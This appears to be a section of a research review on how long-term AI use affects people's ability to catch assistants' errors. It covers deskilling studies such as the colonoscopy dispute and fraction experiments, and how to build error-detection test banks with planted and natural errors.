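Trattner (2026), in *Epistemic Transfer in AI-Assisted Verification*, takes up a related problem: what people who use AI to judge whether claims are true can do later without it. He defines two quantities:

epistemic transfer effect = later accuracy after practising with AI − later accuracy after a comparison activity

tool-removal cost = accuracy with AI now − accuracy without AI now

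To measure the transfer effect, researchers test everyone without AI on new claims, after a delay of perhaps one or two weeks. To measure how much performance drops when the tool is removed, they take people with the same kind of history and randomly assign who has the AI during the test. The assignment must be random because if the assisted questions always come first, as they did in Trattner's two-wave study, practice or tiredness could explain part of the difference between assisted and unassisted scores.

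Despite its name, the tool-removal cost measures what the tool contributes at that moment, not lost skill, and it can be negative. For the programmers who have had comments for six months, the equivalent figure is 30 − 44, or −14 points, so they would do better without them. Newcomers do only 10 points worse with the comments. The global effect can also be split differently, into −6 points that remain when the comments are off and −14 that depend on the comments being on.

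Trattner's most useful point for a long study is that the measured transfer effect depends on what the comparison group did. In his hypothetical example, people score 70% on the later test after practising with AI, 70% after practising without it, and 60% after spending the time on something unrelated. Practising with AI therefore has a transfer effect of 0 points compared with practising without it and +10 points compared with no practice, and both figures are correct.

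A finding of no difference needs its own evidence, because a small study can easily miss a real difference. Trattner asks researchers to decide in advance how small a difference would count as none, and to claim equivalence only if the plausible range of the effect lies entirely within that margin. He also warns that a negative transfer effect relative to a group that practiced actively doesn't show that anyone declined, because both groups may have improved, one faster than the other.

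That warning applies to *deskilling*, the usual name for a negative skilling effect. In Wang and Baiocchi's set-up, people in the never-assisted group keep making the decisions themselves, so the skilling effect is measured against people who are still practicing. The programmers' −6 points could mean that the comments made them worse at reviewing, or that colleagues without comments got better at it.

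The right comparison group depends on what the assistant replaces. A radiologist would otherwise read the scans herself, so she should be compared with radiologists who still do. A shop owner whose assistant drafts contracts she would never have written loses no practice, so she is better compared with people who don't draft contracts. Most workplace assistants take over tasks that people already do, so the main comparison for them should be with people who keep doing those tasks themselves. Comparing users with people who get no practice would make the assistant's effect look better than it is.

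Neither AI-assisted scores nor existing usage records can replace an unassisted test. *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (Wu, Belem and Fu, 2026) found in an experiment with logic puzzles that predictions based on people's AI-assisted performance overestimated how well they did after the AI was gone. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) reviewed designs for studying general-purpose assistants and found none that linked a person's usage records to their later unassisted performance at any meaningful scale.

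### When everyone tested has to see the output

In the patch example, all the programmers reviewed the assistant's patches and only the comments varied, so all of them had a catch rate. Usually, though, the help being studied is the assistant's answer itself. People without it have no output to check and therefore no catch rate, so the global, immediate and skilling effects can't be calculated as differences between catch rates. The closest substitute is how often people get the right answer on tasks that the assistant gets wrong, which is the measure Shi and colleagues used for their unassisted raters.

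The habituation effect doesn't have this problem, because both of its groups have the assistant's output in front of them. For error-catching, it becomes

catch rate after months of use − catch rate on first use,

with both groups judging the same outputs in the same period. The same subtraction for false alarm rates shows whether long-term users have become more accepting of everything or worse at telling good outputs from bad.

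A skilling effect needs a separate test without the assistant. Researchers could ask both groups to do the task themselves, or to find mistakes in work done by people. If long-term users do worse on this test too, they have probably lost some knowledge of the subject or general skill at checking. If they do worse only with the assistant's output, the more likely explanation is how they treat this assistant. Researchers could also borrow Trattner's delay and test some long-term users after a two-week break, to see whether any change lasts after daily use stops.

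These adaptations go beyond what either paper proposes. Wang and Baiocchi assume an algorithm that gives a single recommendation, stays the same throughout the trial and isn't tailored to its user. They say that large language models break all three assumptions, though they expect the same ideas about changing behaviour to apply. Testing everyone on stored outputs restores the assumptions only during the test. In the months before it, the developer may update the model, and each user has a different experience of it. The habituation effect is therefore the effect of using a changing product for months.

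Trattner's transfer test removes the AI, but he recommends that researchers who care about error detection vary whether the AI's advice is correct and report responses to correct and incorrect advice separately.

People who are new to AI are hard to find. Zheng, Zheng and colleagues (2026) recruited 180 people online for *Is That Clear?*, of whom 147 used generative AI daily or weekly and only seven used it rarely. "First use" will therefore usually have to mean first use of a particular assistant or for a particular kind of work. A habituation effect near zero might then mean that months of use change nothing, or that the newcomers had already picked up the same habits from another product.

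### What people can catch and what they do catch

A lower catch rate after months of use could come from lost ability or from less checking, and researchers can use two kinds of test to distinguish these causes. A *prompted test*, in which researchers tell people to look for errors, measures what they are able to catch. An *unprompted test* measures what people catch in practice, during an ordinary task in which errors occur without warning.

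Industrial psychologists draw the same distinction between maximum and typical performance. Drawing on earlier work by Sackett, Zedeck and Fogli, Klehe and Anderson (2007) explain in *Working Hard and Working Smart* that people perform at their maximum when they know they are being evaluated, accept an instruction to do their best, and have to keep up the effort only briefly. Typical performance is what people do over a longer period, without that instruction and without thinking much about being evaluated.

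Klehe and Anderson tested the idea on 138 students, who spent 90 minutes looking up prices on the websites of two hardware retailers. Under maximum conditions, the students tried harder, and their performance depended more on knowledge and skill and less on differences in effort. That supports treating a prompted test mainly as a measure of ability.

Telling people that a study is about spotting phishing can make them better at it. In *The design of phishing studies* (2015), Parsons, McCormac and colleagues gave 117 people a role-play exercise with genuine and fraudulent emails, and told only half of them that the study was about spotting phishing. The informed half were significantly better at telling the two kinds of email apart.

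Crossing the two tests with months of use gives four groups. Suppose they have these catch rates, with the non-users seeing the assistant's output for the first time:

| | Prompted test | Unprompted test |
|---|---|---|
| Users for six months | 60% | 30% |
| Non-users | 58% | 45% |

When told to look for errors, the users do about as well as the non-users. Without that instruction, they catch 15 percentage points fewer than the non-users. The users have kept their ability to find errors but check less often. We can roughly estimate how often each group checks by assuming that people catch no errors in outputs they don't check, and that they check as well at work as in a prompted test. The users then check 30/60, or half, of the outputs, and the non-users check 45/58, or 78%.

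Training these users to recognise errors would not help. They need a reason to look for errors, which a change to the interface or a lighter workload might provide. If their prompted catch rate had also fallen to 45%, reminders to check would not be enough.

An unprompted test alone can also hide a change. Suppose the users caught 70% of the errors when prompted and 45% when not. Their unprompted rate would match the non-users', even though they had become better at recognising errors and were checking fewer outputs.

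Neither Wang and Baiocchi nor Trattner combines months of use with these two kinds of test, so this comparison applies their frameworks to a problem they don't address. The comparison also requires false alarm rates, because a prompt may simply make people more likely to object, whether or not the AI is wrong.

Many real tests fall between the two kinds. Zheng and colleagues gave each participant three responses from an assistant, on tasks such as choosing a smart lock or planning a trip. Two responses broke a stated requirement, for example by proposing a two-week installation when the brief allowed one week. The instructions didn't mention errors but told participants to evaluate each response against the requirements. Participants who received the response immediately named the planted error in 38% of the faulty responses. Without that instruction, participants might well have caught fewer.

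The rest of the experiment suggests that people's checking can easily change while their ability stays the same. Half the participants first answered two clarifying questions from the assistant about their preferences. They spent less time reviewing the responses than the other group and accepted 52% of the faulty ones unchanged, compared with 39%. Answering two questions is very unlikely to have made them less able to spot a missed deadline. They also accepted more of the correct responses (76% compared with 61%), so they seem to have become more accepting in general. The evidence that they caught fewer errors is weaker. They named the planted error in 30% of faulty responses, compared with 38% in the other group, and that difference could be due to chance.

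Asking people whether they check can't replace either test. After the researchers had explained the planted errors, participants who hadn't been asked clarifying questions said they had noticed 50% of them, but they had named 38%. Some may have been wrong about what they noticed, and others may have noticed an error and let it pass. When participants said they had spotted the problem, they still accepted the faulty paragraph 24% of the time.

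Across both groups, 143 of the 180 said they always or often compared options and checked details when working with AI. *Why and How People Check Generative AI Output for Mistakes* (Kelley, Feldmann and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 1,503 Americans, many of whom also said they check AI output. Answers like these show that people know AI can make mistakes, but they don't measure how many of those mistakes people catch.

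### Why errors met in ordinary use mislead

Measuring how often users catch the errors they run into in their own use would be cheaper than giving them the test, but those errors depend on what they ask. Someone who has used an assistant for months may ask it different things from a newcomer, so their two catch rates would cover different errors.

Suppose new and experienced users both catch 80% of obvious errors and 20% of subtle ones. New users ask simple questions, and half the errors they meet are obvious, so they catch 50% overall. Experienced users use the assistant for harder work, where only a fifth of the errors are obvious, so they catch 0.2 × 80% + 0.8 × 20%, or 32%. Experienced users' overall catch rate is 18 points lower, even though they are just as good at catching each kind of error.

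Learning can lower the rate in the same way. A user who discovers that an assistant invents citations may stop asking for them. This makes her a better user, but she no longer encounters the errors she would have caught most easily.

*When Both Sides Adapt* (Li, 2026) gives a hypothetical example in which this reverses the ranking of two models. People first ask for a routine email. Both models produce a usable draft 90% of the time, but one of them writes excellent drafts more often, which encourages people to try something harder. That model is also better at difficult emails, succeeding 70% of the time compared with 30% for the other. For each model, 90 people make a second request. Of these, 80 bring the better model a difficult email, compared with 10 for the weaker model. Across all second requests, the better model succeeds 72.2% of the time and the weaker one 83.3%.

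Li calls a comparison of models on the same prompts a *common-distribution effect*, and a comparison on the prompts each model's users come to bring an *induced-distribution effect*. The same distinction applies when comparing long-term and new users of one assistant.

Real users may change their questions less than Li's example implies. Hicke and Tomlinson (2026), in *Adopt ≠ Adapt*, followed about 12,000 users of Microsoft's Bing Copilot over six months of 2024 and found that individual habits barely changed. Message complexity, for example, rose by 6–10%. Differences between frequent and occasional users were about ten times as large as the changes within individuals and were present from early on. Frequent users brought more complex and more professional tasks.

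So in ordinary usage data, the bigger danger is probably that long-term users differ from new users and would have asked different questions from the start. Researchers also can't use newcomers to infer what long-term users were like at first, because Hicke and Tomlinson found that later arrivals differed from earlier adopters. But their study tracked broad features such as task type and message length, and the errors a user meets could change considerably even if those features barely did.

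Giving people access at random makes the groups comparable, but the assistant may still make different errors for each group. Montgomery, Nyhan and Torres (2018), in *How Conditioning on Posttreatment Variables Can Ruin Your Experiment*, warn that selecting data according to something the treatment may have changed can distort the results of a randomised experiment. Measuring the share of naturally occurring errors that people catch has this problem, because it uses only occasions when the assistant was wrong, and months of use can affect which occasions those are.

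Researchers can fix this by showing everyone the same outputs, including errors they already know about. They still need natural errors to measure how many mistakes get past people in real work. Long-term users could match newcomers on a common test and still let more errors through in their work because they trust the assistant with harder tasks. A developer needs to know how many errors get through to judge the harm its product does, but can't use that figure to tell whether months of use have changed anyone's ability or willingness to catch a given error.

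## What studies of repeated use have found

Most studies of repeated use have measured what people can do without an AI after using it, which is only part of what they need to catch its errors. In several of the experiments, the AI made no errors for participants to catch.

### A month of judging news with a chatbot

*Dialogues with AI Reduce Beliefs in Misinformation* (Rani, Danry and colleagues, 2026) tested whether discussing the news with a chatbot teaches people to spot fake stories on their own. The researchers recruited 105 adults in the US and UK. Of these, 28 dropped out and another 10 failed attention checks, which left 67 people to analyse.

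Each person took part in three sessions of about 40 minutes, in weeks 0, 2 and 4. Every session had the same three steps:

1. *Before the AI*: people judged whether four news items, each a headline with a picture, were real or fake. Two were real and two were AI-generated.
2. *With the AI*: they discussed the same four items with a chatbot, for up to nine exchanges per item, and judged them again.
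3. *After the AI*: they judged four new items on their own.

The chatbot ran on GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, and had access to web search results. The researchers instructed it to argue people out of wrong answers and to back up right ones.

The conversations raised accuracy by an average of 21 points (22.4, 15.3 and 26.1 in the three sessions). People who started with the wrong answer changed it in 81% of conversations, and people who started with the right answer kept it in 99%. These gains mostly show that people follow correct advice.

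Accuracy on the new items, which people judged just after using the AI, fell by about 7.7 points every two weeks and was 15.3 points lower in week 4 than in week 0. Accuracy before each session's conversations changed much less. It was 3.4 points higher in week 2 and 6.8 points lower in week 4, and both differences could be due to chance.

The score at the start of week 4 is the better measure of lasting skill, because two weeks had passed since people last used the chatbot. Its 95% interval runs from a loss of 15.3 points to a gain of 1.7. The study therefore gives good evidence that people did not improve much, but it can't show whether they got worse.

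The decline just after using the AI came almost entirely from fake news items. Accuracy on those fell by 12.9 points every two weeks, compared with a drop of 1.5 points on real items, which could be chance. If people had only become more willing to believe everything, their accuracy on real items should have risen, so they may have become worse at telling real from fake. The evidence for this is weak, because each person judged only two new fake items and two new real ones per session, and the margin of error for real items includes a gain of almost nine points over the month.

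### Why the decline is hard to interpret

Rani and colleagues had no group that did the three sessions without the chatbot, which they acknowledge as a limitation. The 15.3-point decline is therefore a change over time in the same people, not one of the four effects of assistance. People without the chatbot might have declined too, for example because they lost interest by the third session, since the pay did not depend on accuracy. The researchers also spread 49 news items across the sessions, so the fakes in week 4 may have been harder to spot than those in week 0.

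Fatigue could also have contributed to the decline. The new items always came last, after people had had about nine exchanges with the chatbot on each of four items. Rani and colleagues say that fatigue or short-term dependence on the AI could explain why this score fell more than the one at the start of the session. But people presumably got tired in week 0 as well, so fatigue could explain a decline over the month only if it got worse from session to session. The two declines also differ by only 8.5 points, which could be due to chance.

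The study does not test whether people catch an assistant's errors. Beforehand, the researchers ran 55 news items through the chatbot and removed the six it misjudged, so nobody practised catching its mistakes. Spotting fake news without an AI is only a related skill. People used phrases of agreement with the chatbot more often as the month went on (20.9% in week 0 and 28.5% in week 4), and the researchers see this as a sign of growing reliance. But with the six items removed, the chatbot was almost always right, so it was sensible for people to learn to agree with it more often.

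Trattner and his collaborators avoided the fatigue problem by testing people again on another day. They randomly assigned 552 American adults to one of three ways of practising on ten health claims. One group saw an AI's verdict straight away, another saw the evidence and answered before seeing the verdict, and a third practised with sources instead of an AI. After about eight days, 474 people returned and judged 16 new claims with evidence cards but no AI.

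People who answered before seeing the verdict did not do detectably better a week later than people who saw the verdict first, and they may have done worse. Their odds of a right answer were 0.79 times those of the verdict-first group (95% interval 0.62 to 1.00). If the verdict-first group got 70% right, for example, the answer-first group would get about 65% right, with a plausible range of 59% to 70%. The result fits Gajos and Mamykina's finding that deciding first taught people nothing extra. However, Trattner found the data too imprecise to show that the two groups were within five points of each other.

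The researchers also tested the two AI groups soon after practice, on eight further claims:

| | With the AI | Without the AI |
|---|---|---|
| Verdict first | 88.6% | 69.2% |
| Evidence first | 92.1% | 64.3% |

People always judged the four assisted claims before the four unassisted ones, so the gaps of 19 and 28 points don't isolate the AI's effect. Trattner's account compares only the two AI groups with each other, so it doesn't show whether practising with an AI was better or worse than practising without one. Because the assistant gave only correct verdicts, this study doesn't measure how well people catch its errors either.

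### How able people feel

People's accounts of how months of AI use have affected them differ. Rani and colleagues asked participants at the start and end of the month whether the AI had taught them to tell true from false. By their count, 18 of the 67 went from doubting it to believing it. One of these participants complained in week 0 that the AI cited no sources, but said in week 4 that it had taught them to compare several sources. The group's unassisted accuracy did not improve over the month.

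The researchers sorted all the participants into five types this way, including 14 "dependency developers" and 8 "growing skeptics". The counts are only a rough guide, because the paper illustrates both of those types with the same remarks by the same participant.

Hümmer, Durner and colleagues (2026) surveyed students and staff at a German institute three times over about six months for *AI, Metacognition, and the Verification Bottleneck*. Over that time, respondents became less confident that they could check whether solutions to different kinds of problems, including solutions from an AI, were correct.

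| | Wave 1 | Wave 2 | Wave 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| People surveyed | 21 | 36 | 23 |
| Use AI daily | 52.4% | 63.8% | 95.7% |
| Can check simple problems | 100% | 94.3% | 86.4% |
| Can check difficult problems | 85.7% | 91.4% | 68.1% |
| Can check complex problems | 65.0% | 72.7% | 59.1% |

Hümmer and colleagues suggest that people may be giving AI harder tasks while losing confidence that they can evaluate the results. The data are weak evidence for this. The fall on difficult problems was from about 18 of 21 people to about 15 of 22, some people left between waves and others joined, and the researchers ran no statistical tests.

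Confidence is also a poor measure of checking ability. In the last wave, 93.8% of those who rated an AI solution to the hardest problem believed it was correct, but only 47.8% of the submitted answers were correct. (The survey asked only people who had used ChatGPT to rate the solution, so the two figures may cover different people.) If people start out that overconfident, some loss of confidence might mean they have become more realistic. Hümmer and colleagues say they did not measure anyone's ability to verify an answer. They suggest that future studies give people deliberately wrong AI solutions and see whether they find the errors.

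### The dispute over colonoscopy

Rani and colleagues and Trattner both cite a clinical study as a warning about deskilling: Budzyń and colleagues' *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (2025). In a colonoscopy, a doctor examines the bowel with a camera, partly to look for adenomas, which are growths that can turn into cancer. AI tools can now mark possible growths in the video. Budzyń and colleagues looked at how doctors performed without the AI once they had begun to use it routinely.

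*Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, describes a study of 19 experienced endoscopists at four Polish centres. They performed 1,443 colonoscopies without AI, 795 in the three months before their centres introduced it and 648 in the three months after. They found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of the earlier procedures and 22.4% of the later ones, a fall of 6.0 percentage points (95% interval 1.6 to 10.5).

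The review's main objection is that the researchers compared two periods instead of randomly assigning doctors to use AI, so the mix of patients, the season or some longer trend could also have changed between them. The review adds that each period lasted only three months and that all the centres were in one country. Trattner likewise accepts the study as a reason for concern but not as proof that AI caused the fall.

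The number of adenomas a doctor finds depends heavily on the mix of patients. HMP Global Learning Network, a medical news outlet, reports that the odds of detection were 3.6 times as high in patients aged 60 or over as in younger ones, and 1.8 times as high in men as in women. The regression behind these figures also included exposure to AI, which had an odds ratio of 0.69. The raw counts give a ratio of about 0.73, so adjusting for age and sex made the association with AI slightly stronger. A shift towards younger or female patients is therefore unlikely to explain the lower detection after exposure to AI, but a change in something the regression left out, such as the reasons patients came for the examination, could still explain it.

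The researchers defended their interpretation to The Hospitalist, a medical news publication, calling the fall "a genuine change in behavior". They said it appeared in several centres and among most of the endoscopists, each of whom had done more than 2,000 colonoscopies. One unusual centre is therefore unlikely to have produced the result, but a seasonal or national trend could have, since it would have affected all four centres at once. A comparison with centres still without AI in the same months would have been much more convincing.

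The researchers were also surprised that detection fell more in centres that had started with higher rates. These larger falls could mean that the AI affects even very good doctors, but they could also have happened without it, because a centre whose rate is unusually high for three months will often fall back towards its normal level.

Even if the AI did cause the fall, the doctors may not have lost any skill. A routine colonoscopy resembles an unprompted test, and after some weeks with a tool that marks growths for them, doctors might search the screen less thoroughly without it. Budzyń and colleagues worded their conclusion cautiously, writing that exposure to AI "might reduce" detection, "suggesting a negative effect on endoscopist behaviour". Rani and colleagues cite the result but state it more strongly, writing that doctors became worse at detecting cancer on their own.

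The study comes closer to estimating the skilling effect than the other three effects of assistance, but it compares doctors with their own past performance instead of with doctors who never had the AI. It also doesn't measure how well doctors catch the AI's errors. To measure that, researchers would need to count the adenomas that the AI failed to mark while it was switched on, and how many of those the doctors found.

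The review found no other direct evidence on whether clinicians lose skill after using AI. A smaller study suggests that training with AI may instead help beginners. *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training* (Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues, 2025) looked back at the independent work of six endoscopists and reported better quality measures for those who had trained with AI than for those who had trained conventionally. With only six doctors, ordinary differences in talent could explain the result. It is still plausible that beginners learn from a tool that shows them growths they would have overlooked, while experts, who have less to learn, mainly lose practice.

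Researchers also disagree about how much the AI helps while it is on. *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, a newer trial that draws on Norway's national endoscopy registry, notes that randomised trials found higher detection rates with AI but that more recent studies of ordinary practice have questioned the benefit. If the benefit in ordinary practice is small, even a modest loss of unassisted skill could outweigh it. The present evidence is a good reason for hospitals to track unassisted detection, but it is too weak to show how much skill, if any, their doctors are losing.

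### Losing the AI after minutes, or after years

Randomised experiments can show cause and effect more clearly, though most of them are short. *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (Liu, Christian and colleagues, 2026) reports three experiments on fractions and reading comprehension, with 1,222 participants in total. Some participants had GPT-5 in a sidebar for the first part of the task and could get a complete answer by asking. The researchers then removed it without warning and gave everyone the same three problems to solve alone. Participants could skip a problem, and there was no penalty for wrong answers.

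| | People analysed | Solved, after using AI | Solved, never had AI | Skipped, after using AI | Skipped, never had AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fractions, first experiment | 305 | 57% | 74% | 20% | 11% |
| Fractions, second experiment | 585 | 71% | 77% | 10% | 7% |
| Reading comprehension | 168 | 76% | 89% | 8% | 1% |

The 17-point gap in the first experiment is probably too large. The researchers excluded people who solved fewer than three of the first 12 problems, but someone in the AI group who was bad at fractions could pass that test by copying the AI's answers. They excluded 43 of the 163 people in the group without AI and only 6 of the 191 with it, so the AI group kept more of its weaker members. In the second experiment, they excluded people based on a test taken before the AI was available, and the gap shrank to six points. The difference in skipping was no longer statistically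 significant.

How people used the AI seems to matter. In the second experiment, 61% of those with access said they had mainly asked for answers, and they later solved 65% of the problems without it. Those who had mainly asked for hints or clarification solved 76%, about the same as people who never had the AI. People chose how to use it, so part of this difference may come from existing differences between the people in each group. But the four groups had done about equally well on the test at the start, which makes that explanation less likely.

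These experiments estimate something like a skilling effect after 10 to 15 minutes of use. Liu and colleagues tested people immediately afterwards, and they note that nobody knows whether the effect lasts for hours or days, or builds up with daily use. The group without AI had also just practised on 11 or 12 fraction problems, so the AI group may have missed out on practice without losing any skill.

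The results on skipping are perhaps the most relevant to catching errors. Liu and colleagues suggest that quick answers change people's sense of how long a task should take, which makes working alone feel harder. If so, people might also become less willing to check an assistant's answer by opening a source or redoing a calculation. The experiments did not test this, because the AI had the correct solution to every problem.

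Wu and colleagues found less sign of harm in their experiment with logic puzzles. They randomly assigned people to three groups for 20 minutes and analysed the results of 124. One group had no AI. The other two could ask an AI for the correct position of one of six objects at a time, losing a fraction of a point per request, with a smaller deduction in one group than in the other. When everyone later worked alone, the three groups were equally accurate, but people who had had the smaller deduction took about 112 seconds per puzzle, compared with 92 for those who had had no AI.

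Wu and colleagues also report that people who asked for help did worse afterwards than people who didn't, getting 3.42 objects right per minute compared with 3.86. This comparison is weaker than the randomised one, because people who find the puzzles hard are more likely to ask for help. But in the randomised comparison, 33 of the 82 people who could ask for help never did, which would have diluted any effect of using the AI.

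The share of time people spent working alone before asking the AI weakly predicted how much they improved, but the number of requests they made did not. As with Liu and colleagues' participants, people seem to learn less when the AI replaces their own attempt than when they try first.

Trattner summarises three further studies in which people worked without the AI afterwards:

- Bastani and colleagues (2025) gave high-school students AI help with mathematics practice. Students with unrestricted help did better during practice but worse afterwards than students who had had no AI. A version that acted more like a tutor largely avoided the harm.
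- Shen and Tamkin (2026) randomly gave some programmers an AI while they learned an unfamiliar code library. Those with the AI ended up with a weaker grasp of the library.
- Karny and colleagues (2024) used a decision-making task in which conditions kept changing. People did better with the AI, and the researchers detected neither a loss of skill nor any lasting learning after its removal.

Of these, Shen and Tamkin's study is the most relevant to catching errors. Wu and colleagues note that the programmers' weaknesses included reading code and debugging, and people need both to find a mistake in an assistant's patch. But a programmer who does badly on debugging questions about a new library may be no worse than before at reviewing AI-written code in a language she knows well. The researchers also observed that some ways of working with the AI preserved learning, particularly those in which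 people stayed mentally engaged.

Karny and colleagues' result is a useful reminder that a loss isn't inevitable, though it is not proof that people kept all their skill.

The longest study in this group covers 30 months and 26,811 secondary-school students in China. According to Trattner, Strömberg and colleagues (2026) estimated that students who adopted AI got higher marks for homework but lower marks in closed-book exams, and later did worse in entrance exams. The researchers compared students who adopted AI at different times rather than assigning it at random. This comparison works only if the later adopters show what would have happened to the earlier ones without AI, which may not be true if students whose marks were already falling were more likely to start using it.

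These studies make it plausible that people who let an AI do their work become less able to do it themselves, or at least learn less than they otherwise would. The effects vary with the task and with how people use the AI. The studies also show only part of how AI use could affect error-catching. An experiment with an assistant that is always right can measure what people lose by practising less, but not what they might gain by learning where the assistant tends to fail. Such experiments may therefore make long-term use look worse than it is.

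### What remains unmeasured

Studies of people who repeatedly use fallible AI have mostly measured trust and reliance. De Jong describes several. In experiments on repeated legal decisions, Kahr and colleagues found that trust depended on how accurate the AI was, what kind of explanation it gave and when its errors occurred. In a field study, they found that logistics experts came to trust an AI planning system even though they recognised its imperfections. Riedl and Bogert tracked chess players using AI feedback and found that whether the players improved or stagnated depended on how they engaged with it.

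The logistics study shows why measuring trust can't replace measuring a catch rate. An expert who trusts a system more after a year may have stopped checking it, or may have learned exactly which plans need checking. De Jong points out that this kind of research measures whether people rely on the AI appropriately over time, not whether they can still reason without it. The experiments on unaided performance do measure reasoning without the AI, but not what people do with its wrong answers.

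Another gap is the small amount of use. Participants in Rani and colleagues' four-week study spent about two hours on it in total. *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution* (Jolakoski, Trajanov and colleagues, 2026) describes a study by Kosmyna and colleagues (2025) in which 54 adults wrote essays in three 20-minute sessions over four months. A programmer can easily spend more time than that with an assistant in a single day. People who wrote with a language model were worse at recalling quotations immediately afterwards, which may reflect that session more than the four months.

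None of the studies described here has estimated how habituation affects the catch rate, and none has combined prompted and unprompted tests. The repeat experiments by Jain and colleagues came closest, but they did not isolate the effect of practice with the assistant.

Rani and colleagues could have run a small version of the missing test. The chatbot misjudged six news items, and people's answers on those items would have shown how often they resisted it when it was wrong, and whether they did so less often in week 4 than in week 0. Comparing them with a group that first used the chatbot in week 4 would have given an estimate of habituation, though a very imprecise one with only six items.

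## Building the error-detection test

A study that lasts for months needs an *item bank*, a stock of correct and wrong outputs with known answers, large enough for every participant to see new ones in each round of testing. If researchers reused a handful of wrong outputs, participants would remember them.

### Choosing the domain and the errors

The bank should cover work that participants already do with the assistant, in a field where experts can establish whether an output is right. Results from one field may not hold in another. In Shi and colleagues' study, committees with the list of candidate answers gained more than 30 points on a dataset about bias but lost 26 points on one about facts. A developer who wants to know about contract reviewers will therefore learn more from 100 errors in contracts than from 15 errors in each of seven fields.

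If researchers include errors in proportion to how often the assistant makes them, harmless slips may fill most of the bank. It is better to start from the errors that would do damage if nobody noticed them, and to include enough of each type to report it separately. Researchers also need to decide in advance what counts as a catch:

| Type of error | Example | What counts as a catch |
|---|---|---|
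| False fact | A briefing gives the wrong year for a law | Marking the year as wrong |
| Invented source | A legal brief cites a judgment that doesn't exist | Reporting that the judgment can't be found |
| Faulty reasoning | A report treats a correlation as a cause | Identifying the step that doesn't follow |
| Code bug | A patch skips the last record in a file | Pointing to the faulty line, or writing a test that fails |
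| Omission | A summary of a lease leaves out a penalty clause | Naming what is missing |
| Unsafe action | An agent plans to delete a folder that has no backup | Stopping the action or asking for a backup |

Omissions leave nothing on the page to mark, so the test needs a place where people can write what is missing.

The instructions should not list these types, even in a prompted test. *Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception* (Wolfe, 2016) describes an experiment in which 24 radiologists searched chest scans for small white nodules. The researchers had put a picture of a gorilla into one scan, and only four reported it. Someone told to check the citations in a brief might similarly overlook a missing clause.

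Wolfe also describes how finding one target makes people less likely to report a second, so each planted error should appear in its own output.

### Natural and planted errors

Researchers can collect *natural errors*, which the assistant made on its own, or use *planted errors*, which they put into its outputs themselves. Natural errors are realistic by definition, but researchers can't choose their type or difficulty. The collection is also biased because it contains only errors that somebody noticed, so the most convincing ones are probably missing.

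Researchers who plant the errors themselves can control what kind they are and how hard they are to spot. For example, they can write 20 wrong dates, some obvious and some subtle, and prepare a correct and a faulty version of each output, identical except for the error. Each participant sees only one version of each output. If people flag the correct version almost as often as the faulty one, they are reacting to something other than the error.

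Errors planted for a test risk looking artificial. Many airports test their baggage screeners with software that inserts stored X-ray images of weapons into images of passengers' bags. In *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* (Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger, 2022), 51 screeners rated a random sample of 600 such images. They judged that 24% contained visible flaws, such as a weapon that seemed to pass through another object, 26% showed an unrealistic scene, such as a gun lying on top of a small purse, and 34% had at least one of these problems. A screener who learned to recognise bad editing could score well on the test and still miss real weapons.

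Planting an error in a written document can create a contradiction that a natural error might not have produced. For example, if a researcher changes a sales figure in the second paragraph but leaves the total in the fifth, the reader can notice that the two don't match. To avoid this, the researcher can have the assistant write the rest of the document from the wrong figure. Researchers can then show reviewers a mixture of natural and planted errors, with every error marked, and ask which ones were planted. If the reviewers guess better than chance, the planted errors need more work.

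A good test bank contains both natural and planted errors. Natural errors show what the planted ones should look like, and including some in every test lets researchers check that the planted ones are hard enough to catch. If people catch 70% of the planted errors but only 40% of the natural ones, the planted errors are too easy.

### Reference answers and correct outputs

Trattner recommends giving each item a documented reference answer based on high-quality evidence, and recording any disagreements between the people who settled it. For an assistant's outputs, two experts could independently check each one against the sources, and a third could resolve any disagreements. If the experts still can't agree, the item should be removed from the bank. Outputs with planted errors need the same check, because the assistant may have made other mistakes in them.

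Correct outputs can be the hardest to confirm. An expert can show that a memo is wrong by finding one error, but must check all of it before calling it right. Wolfe remarks that it is surprisingly hard to get a group of radiologists to agree that a normal chest X-ray shows nothing suspicious.

Shi and colleagues accepted only datasets in which at least 90% of the reference answers were accurate. That may be enough when errors are common, but not when researchers are looking for rare natural errors. Suppose an assistant produces 2,000 outputs, 100 of them wrong, and experts misjudge 5% of the wrong outputs and 5% of the correct ones. They will label 190 outputs as wrong, but 95 of those will be correct. A user who never made a mistake would flag only 95 of those 190 and get a catch rate of 50%. A second check of every output labelled wrong would remove most of the mistaken labels.

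Researchers should be cautious about leaving this work to another AI model, which may miss the same errors as the assistant. Shi and colleagues rejected some datasets because the reference answers relied on language models whose judgements nobody had validated.

The bank needs correct outputs too, so that researchers can measure false alarms. In Shi and colleagues' results on plans for a household robot, committees became less accurate on unsafe plans but more accurate on safe ones, so people may simply have become readier to approve any plan. The results on unsafe plans alone would have suggested that people had become worse at recognising danger.

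Some of the correct outputs should look suspicious, such as a surprising but true statistic or unusual code that works. If every correct output looks ordinary, people can score well by flagging whatever seems odd.

### How common errors should be

People miss more targets when targets are rare, which psychologists call the *low-prevalence effect*. In the classic experiment, described in *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect*, people missed 7% of targets when half the images contained one and 30% when only 1% did. In *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI*, Epping, Caplin and colleagues (2026) reanalysed experiments in which students classified images of white blood cells as cancerous or healthy. When 10% of the cells were cancerous, students missed 51.1% of the cancerous ones, even though the researchers had told them the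 proportion.

Experts also miss more when what they are looking for is rare. Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013), in *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, added 50 mammograms with cancer and 50 without to the normal work of a hospital's screening service, spread over nine months so that cancer remained rare. Six radiologists later read the same 100 mammograms in a test session, where half showed cancer. In normal work, radiologists missed 30% of the cancers, more than double the rate in the test session, and raised somewhat fewer false alarms. Rarity may not explain the whole gap, because the radiologists presumably also read more carefully when they knew that every case was part of a test. Either way, a test in which half of an assistant's outputs are wrong will probably greatly overstate how well users catch errors at work.

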